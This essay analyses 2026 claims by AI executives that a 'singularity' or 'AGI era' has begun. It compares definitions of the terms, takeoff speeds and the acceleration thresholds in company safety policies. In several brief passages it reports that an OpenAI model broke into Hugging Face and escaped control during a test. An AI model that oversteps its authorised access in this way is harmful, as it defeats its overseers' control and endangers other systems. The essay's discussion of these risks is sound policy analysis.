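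The breach is evidence about control, which is different from general ability and from the pace of change. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's program, escaped its author's control and disabled thousands of computers, and nobody thought it was intelligent. Altman may have been thinking of something more impressive, OpenAI's unreleased model Astra. According to Axios, the company spent the following week briefing officials in Washington about Astra, which it said had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

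The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and rejected them all. He argued that people haven't merged with machines, that they can still see some way into the future, and that no AI can do everything the best experts can. To the claim that growth is beyond human control, he replied that people could switch the systems off and mostly don't because of greed.

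This last reply is weaker than it looks, because if companies could stop but never will, the courts and schools trying to keep up with them are no better off than if stopping were impossible.

### Does "singularity" have a precise meaning?

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, published the best-known reply to Altman, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), on 31 July. They wrote that "singularity" has "a precise meaning", which they take from Vinge's 1993 essay. By that definition, a machine repeatedly improves itself and machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. In their view, current systems do neither.

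This is a good definition because its first part keeps the singularity distinct from AGI, but it isn't the only one. Vinge's own essay supports more than one reading, and Ulam had used the word 35 years earlier without mentioning intelligent machines. People who use Kurzweil's definition aren't misusing the word.

Riemer and Peter's argument about the second part also undermines their claim that the definition is precise. They say human and machine intelligence are so different that there is "no single ladder" for both to climb, and that asking which is greater "does not compute". If so, no machine could ever meet the definition. A more modest version of their argument works better, which is that the comparison is unclear only while machines are better at some tasks and worse at others, as they were in July 2026. A machine that beat people at every task would exceed them whichever tasks you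 thought most important. This version supports the answer "not yet" without making the question meaningless.

On self-improvement, Riemer and Peter point out that an AI model is fixed by the time the public uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged by the attack. To make a model smarter, engineers have to train it again with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

None of this rules out recursive self-improvement. In Good's argument, a machine designs a better machine without having to change itself. So the important question is how much of the work earlier models do in building each new one.

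Riemer and Peter accept that models produce training data, tune prompts and write code, but say that people start every such project. This is accurate but understates how much the models were doing. In *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, Hoque cites Anthropic's report that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. He also describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini models to find better algorithms, including some for training Gemini itself. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably in large part because of AI, which makes the fact that people start the projects seem less reassuring.

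The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the research it does, because one good idea about training can matter more than ten thousand lines of routine software. Axios reported in August that people were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and running the computing infrastructure. Riemer and Peter were therefore right that AI hadn't taken over its own improvement, but they were wrong to attribute this to the fixed weights of a finished model.

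### Brockman's AGI era

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". The Washington Post reported a blunter remark, "I think we're there", which *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) repeats. But Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

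According to Constantin, OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. If Brockman was using that definition, he was also announcing a capability singularity. He made no claim about society's ability to adapt.

His evidence was narrower than his conclusion. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he emphasised that Astra could use a computer to fill in forms and move through spreadsheets, "often at superhuman speed". He also pointed to its score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that compares how well people and machines cope with unfamiliar problems. The foundation that runs the test called Astra meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster.

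Toby Walsh, who doubts that a singularity will follow human-level AI, told Information Age he was very confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra couldn't. He was probably right, but such failures would rule out AGI only if the definition required *every* human ability. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work, and a machine could do that while failing at a few things that children find easy.

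Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a better objection when she asked which humans Astra was supposed to be smarter than, at what tasks, and with what tools. Without answers to those questions, nobody can say whether Brockman was right. A few days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", but he didn't answer them either.

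On another podcast, *Sources*, Altman had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, reports that Altman was confident in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but by August was already saying that the term wasn't useful. His complaint is reasonable, but it applies at least as well to "the singularity", which he had used without defining.

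The table shows what each speaker's own words imply about the two definitions at the time.

| Speaker | Do machines already exceed people in general? | Is change already too fast for people to adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | No, but superintelligence is "close" | No, people can adapt to almost anything |
| Musk, January 2026 | No, but they will by the end of 2026 or 2027 | Not addressed |
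| Hassabis, May 2026 | No, AGI will come in about 2030 | Not in general, but ordinary regulation is too slow |
| Altman, July 2026 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Brockman, September 2026 | Yes, if AGI means "generally smarter than humans" | Not addressed |

Only Brockman said that machines had already reached the threshold, and he used the word "AGI". None of the leaders listed in the table who announced a singularity claimed that people could no longer adapt.

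Hassabis and Brockman also relied on hindsight. Hassabis thought people would realise in ten years that they had been in the foothills, and Brockman thought they would look back and date AGI to about the time of Astra. An acceleration singularity may be hard to recognise while it is happening, so it makes sense to judge it in hindsight. This makes less sense for AGI, because a company that had defined the term could test its model on the day of release.

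### What the AGI clause was worth

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a large financial stake in the meaning of "AGI". According to OpenAI's description of its corporate structure, Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI would therefore have benefited from an early declaration, which would have let it keep its most valuable systems out of the licence, while Microsoft would have benefited from a late one.

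That gives a practical reason for the leaked agreement's other definition of AGI, which Hanna and Bender describe as based on $100 billion in profit. If a system did most office work better than people but was expected to make only $20 billion, OpenAI's board could have called it AGI under the charter, but it wouldn't have met the profit definition. The choice of definition would change only who owned the rights to the system.

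In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. By the launch of Astra, this requirement no longer mattered. When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

In June 2025, when Altman wrote that the takeoff had started, declaring AGI could have set off a dispute with Microsoft, but writing about the event horizon could not. There is no evidence that he chose his words for this reason. Still, an announcement is more informative when the speaker has something to lose by making it. By September 2026, OpenAI could announce an AGI era without setting off a dispute over its licence, and Siegler concluded that the company had no reason to avoid using the term for marketing.

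### Are these words only marketing?

Some critics think that terms such as "AGI" have always been used mainly to persuade. The journalist Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute in 2024, described "AGI" as a way to attract investment, sell to businesses, recruit staff and increase OpenAI's influence. The same suspicion applies to Musk, who made his January announcement as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Electrek also connects his claims about AI with falling sales at Tesla.

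Hanna and Bender call AGI a "vague signifier" that helps technology companies get public money and avoid accountability. They argue that promises of AGI helped justify both Stargate, a huge data centre programme, and a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. They advise anyone who hears such a promise to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up.

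Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to the language of danger as well as hype. He wrote a few days after President Trump told the United Nations that he wanted to call advanced AI "super intelligence", and that whoever won it would win. Sinha thinks such terms encourage people to see software as a mind. When people call the Hugging Face breach "rogue agency", for example, they may pay less attention to the company that ran the test. Riemer and Peter made the same point.

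Some people inside the industry partly agree. At Stanford, Hassabis criticised other AI leaders for sounding far too certain, and suggested the public might be detecting "ulterior motives", such as raising money. But marketing doesn't fully explain his own remark about the foothills. His interviewer suggested that Google's press team hadn't been thrilled with it, and Hassabis said he had used the word because society doesn't have long to prepare.

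A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. In Sinha's own history, for example, John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 mainly to distinguish a funding proposal from a rival field. The name was branding, but researchers went on to build a great deal of real technology under it.

People who can't agree on what "the singularity" means might still be noticing the same real change, just as historians who disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, or whether it was a revolution, agree that factories and railways changed the world. Axios quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who described the change without using "AGI" or "singularity" when he wrote that AI is advancing faster than political, economic and legal institutions were designed to handle. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes another commentator,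 Szczerba, who thinks that Altman's gentler kind of singularity may be under way but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle or a point of no return.

This defence works only if the speaker can say what the change is and what would count against it. Hassabis did this reasonably well. If AGI arrives in 2030 and the following decade looks like the one before it, he will have been wrong. Altman's gentle singularity is much harder to test. His essay says that wonders quickly become routine and the change feels manageable, so an ordinary-looking decade would fit his account about as well as an extraordinary one.

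## What do researchers and safety policies say instead of "singularity"?

Many people who study advanced AI stopped using the word "singularity" long before company leaders began announcing one. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reasons in *Superintelligence* (2014). He complained that the word had many different senses and had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he used the terms "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" instead.

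Bostrom did not object to the idea of very fast change. In the same passage, he considered what would happen if the economy made another jump as large as the ones that followed farming and industry. World output would then double about every two weeks, or 26 times a year, which would multiply it by about 67 million annually. He pointed out that today's growth might have seemed just as preposterous to people in earlier eras. He could describe this possibility exactly with a doubling time, so he did not need the word "singularity".

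AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, says that people have used the term inconsistently and that the alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer uses it much. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind still use it in a passage headed "Is the Singularity near?", and they acknowledge in a footnote that people now commonly use the term for the outcome of any rapid rise in AI capability, even if the formula describing that rise never reaches infinity. LessWrong also still has an entry for the term, but mostly uses it to mean an intelligence explosion.

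### What each replacement keeps

The newer terms divide up the old idea.

| Term | Part of the old idea | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion; recursive self-improvement | The mechanism, in which AI builds better AI | How the rest of the world changes |
| Takeoff speed | The rate of change | What causes it |
| Transformative AI | The effect on society | How capable the AI is |
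| Superintelligence | The level of ability | How quickly AI gets there |

Naming the mechanism gave people something to calculate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. Researchers who estimate r are asking much the same question.

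Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, as a real example of a loop that levelled off. Each version produced better games for the next one to learn from, but the gains shrank.

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who helped to popularise the idea of AI as a "normal technology", describes several more steps that would have to come before an explosion. A company can hand tasks to AI without automating them, automate tasks without automating a whole process, and automate a process without making faster progress. Faster progress need not be recursive, and recursive progress need not be explosive. As evidence, he points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software moderately faster, but they still need human engineers, and it is unclear how much their customers have benefited. AI research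 may turn out differently, but the example shows why a high share of automated work is weak evidence of an explosion.

Researchers call the transition to superintelligence "takeoff". AISafety.info calls a takeoff hard if it is sudden and soft if it is gradual, and treats "FOOM" as a rough synonym for a hard takeoff. How fast takeoff happens is a separate question from what causes it. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce leaps big enough to make recursive self-improvement unnecessary. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but will start gradually.

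Christiano measures takeoff by economic output. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. He calls this a "slow" takeoff, but a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, roughly twice as fast as China's during its boom.

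Bostrom instead measured takeoff by the time between human-level machines and superintelligence. He called it fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or longer. Suppose a laboratory went from AGI to superintelligence in a week, while drug trials and planning hearings held world economic growth at 3%. Takeoff would be over by Bostrom's measure but wouldn't have started by Christiano's. "Takeoff speed" was meant to be clearer than "singularity", but it is still somewhat ambiguous unless writers specify whether they mean AI capability or economic growth.

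In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AI doesn't have to match people at most tasks, so a collection of narrow systems could qualify. Because the definition depends on the AI's effects, nobody could establish in a laboratory that a newly finished system was transformative.

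The term also encourages people to expect one big transition. Genewein and colleagues think a series of transformative changes is more likely, and describe a possible early one, which they call "cognitive industrialization". They estimate that the cost of computing for a fixed piece of AI work falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This could happen even if the best models stopped improving, so it would need neither superintelligence nor an intelligence explosion.

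### How Google DeepMind defines superintelligence

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay published in November by the DeepMind Institute, describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technological paradigms, better coordination between AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. Only the last route depends on Good's loop, so someone can predict superintelligence without predicting an intelligence explosion.

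In their longer report, Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for superintelligence at the level of large groups of human experts. One reason is that a superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which would make it hard to decide whether to compare it with a person or an organisation.

They base this informal definition on a mathematical one, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages how well a system performs on every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

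score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × performance on the task

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks therefore count for more. A task that takes 12 bits to describe has a quarter of the weight of one that takes 10.

On this scale, AGI and superintelligence are regions of a continuum. Genewein and colleagues don't set exact scores for either because they think it is enough that the two are far apart. This works well for discussing possible routes, but a safety rule has to take effect on a particular date. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since it covers infinitely many tasks and no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The report also lists measuring general intelligence above the human level with a finite test as an unsolved problem.

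Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, shows what the separate terms make possible. He divides a common view in AI circles into three claims:

1. AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, which will dramatically speed up progress.
2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans.
3. Those systems will radically transform the world very soon after they arrive.

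Williams notes that each claim combines a direction with a speed and scale. You could accept all three directions but reject the word "soon" wherever it appears. You could also accept the first two claims in full but expect the transformation to take fifty years. You can't express either position by saying "the singularity is coming".

### Capability thresholds and acceleration thresholds

AI companies publish safety policies that set thresholds for taking extra precautions. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, and an acceleration threshold is based on how fast progress is going. This difference resembles the one between the two definitions of the singularity, but it can affect a company's obligations.

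A company can test a finished model for a capability before releasing it. Research speed is harder to measure because it has to be tracked across a whole research programme over time. If a company needs six months of data to be confident that its pace has doubled, it will make what used to be a year's progress while it waits. However, capability tests can miss an acceleration that comes from thousands of modestly capable agents working together. They can also trigger a warning about a highly capable model that speeds up research very little because computing power is limited.

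Capability thresholds can also be difficult to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would have liked.

In March 2025, Anthropic separated two kinds of threshold. An AI system reaches the first if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the second if it can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling combines growth in computing power with better algorithms.

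The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives two ways for a model to reach "Critical", its highest level of AI self-improvement. The model can be a superhuman research scientist, or it can produce a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one, acknowledging that a measurement of speed will probably come late. A lower level, "High", is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

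The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has a threshold of each kind. The table lists the main thresholds.

| Company | Capability threshold | Acceleration threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work (2025) | Doubles the 2018–2024 rate of AI progress (2026) |
| OpenAI | Is a superhuman research scientist | Makes a generational improvement five times as fast as in 2024, for several months |
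| Google DeepMind | Can automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost | Has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates |

OpenAI's speed threshold is much higher than Anthropic's, so a company whose rate of progress had tripled would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Google DeepMind gives no number, which leaves more room for judgment.

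None of these thresholds requires anyone to decide whether a system is AGI. A specialised research system could cross all of them, while a machine at the level of the median adult might not cross any, even though Genewein and colleagues would call it AGI.

### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and defined the acceleration threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the former. (It continued to call this a "capability threshold", although it measures speed.)

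Anthropic would have reached the threshold much earlier under the productivity reading than under the other. By Cotra's rough method, doubling the researchers' speed would make algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of all progress, AI as a whole would improve about 1.2 times as fast.

Narayanan gives a reason to prefer Anthropic's reading. He describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. But he adds that productivity is visible immediately, while true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. A company that measures aggregate progress is therefore tracking the right quantity, but it may not know how much progress has occurred until long afterwards.

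People can also agree on "twice as fast" and still differ by a factor of ten about what would count, because they start from different estimates of recent growth. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic estimated that effective computing power for the most capable models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of growth at that rate in a single year would be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which the company rounded to 1,000. Genewein and colleagues' conservative estimate of recent growth is 10-fold a year, so two years' progress would be 100-fold. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

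On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected.

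METR's estimate of a rough doubling doesn't contradict that statement, because the threshold is measured from an earlier baseline and METR didn't attribute all of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8, slightly less than double.

Counting expected acceleration is sensible, since a company that waits for proof may act too late. But it makes the threshold depend on a forecast, and outsiders can't test a forecast about unreleased models. A company could use this rule to announce early that it had crossed the threshold, or to keep predicting that the threshold was still a year away. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes risk reports with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them, but the review helps only if the reviewers see the evidence behind the forecast.

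Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences than it once might have had. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy required Anthropic to stop training an AI that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that it would be safe. In February, Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses, partly because one executive thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

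According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, once Anthropic reaches the threshold for automated research, it now commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Its commitment on chemical and biological weapons is more concrete, because those thresholds require specific protections such as access controls and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic can pause development whenever it thinks it should, but reaching the automated research threshold doesn't require it to. OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter on paper, since it requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

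### Is the explosion the wrong frame?

Noah Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs centres on an intelligence explosion. People argue about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to "pace the frontier" (slow or pause AI progress) to prevent it. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

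There are good reasons for his doubt. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if AI research never sped up again, and the companies' weapons thresholds don't mention acceleration. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without an intelligence explosion. Falling prices can also create danger. If an attack on a power grid needs $1 billion of computing today, only a few states and companies can attempt it, but a criminal gang could afford it in eight years if prices fall at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate. Someone who worries only about an explosion could wrongly conclude that AI is safe if they learned that r is below 1.

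The usual reply, which Astral Codex Ten makes about takeoff, is that speed determines how much time there is to respond. A slow takeoff will give people time to see that something enormous is happening, test weaker systems, learn from their failures and bring in governments. If takeoff is sudden, the safety methods have to work the first time, and whoever builds the system may have no useful warning.

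For example, suppose a model shows the first clear sign of some danger, and without any speedup, a model that could do serious harm would follow two years later. A government that needs 18 months to pass and enforce a rule would finish six months early. If progress doubles in speed, the harmful model arrives after 12 months, six months before the rule is enforced.

The reply is convincing about speed, but it doesn't justify making the explosion the centre of the discussion. In the example, one doubling makes the government late, even if progress never accelerates again. Smith could therefore be right that people spend too much time on whether an explosion will happen, but they would still need to measure how fast AI is improving.

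Narayanan would regulate the fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people at any stage. He thinks it is a more important and manageable target than superintelligence or a limit on computing power, because people who handle the work between automated tasks can notice a problem and intervene, and a closed loop removes those opportunities. A regulator could check whether people were still involved without first measuring the pace of progress, but would also have to check that they understood what they were approving.
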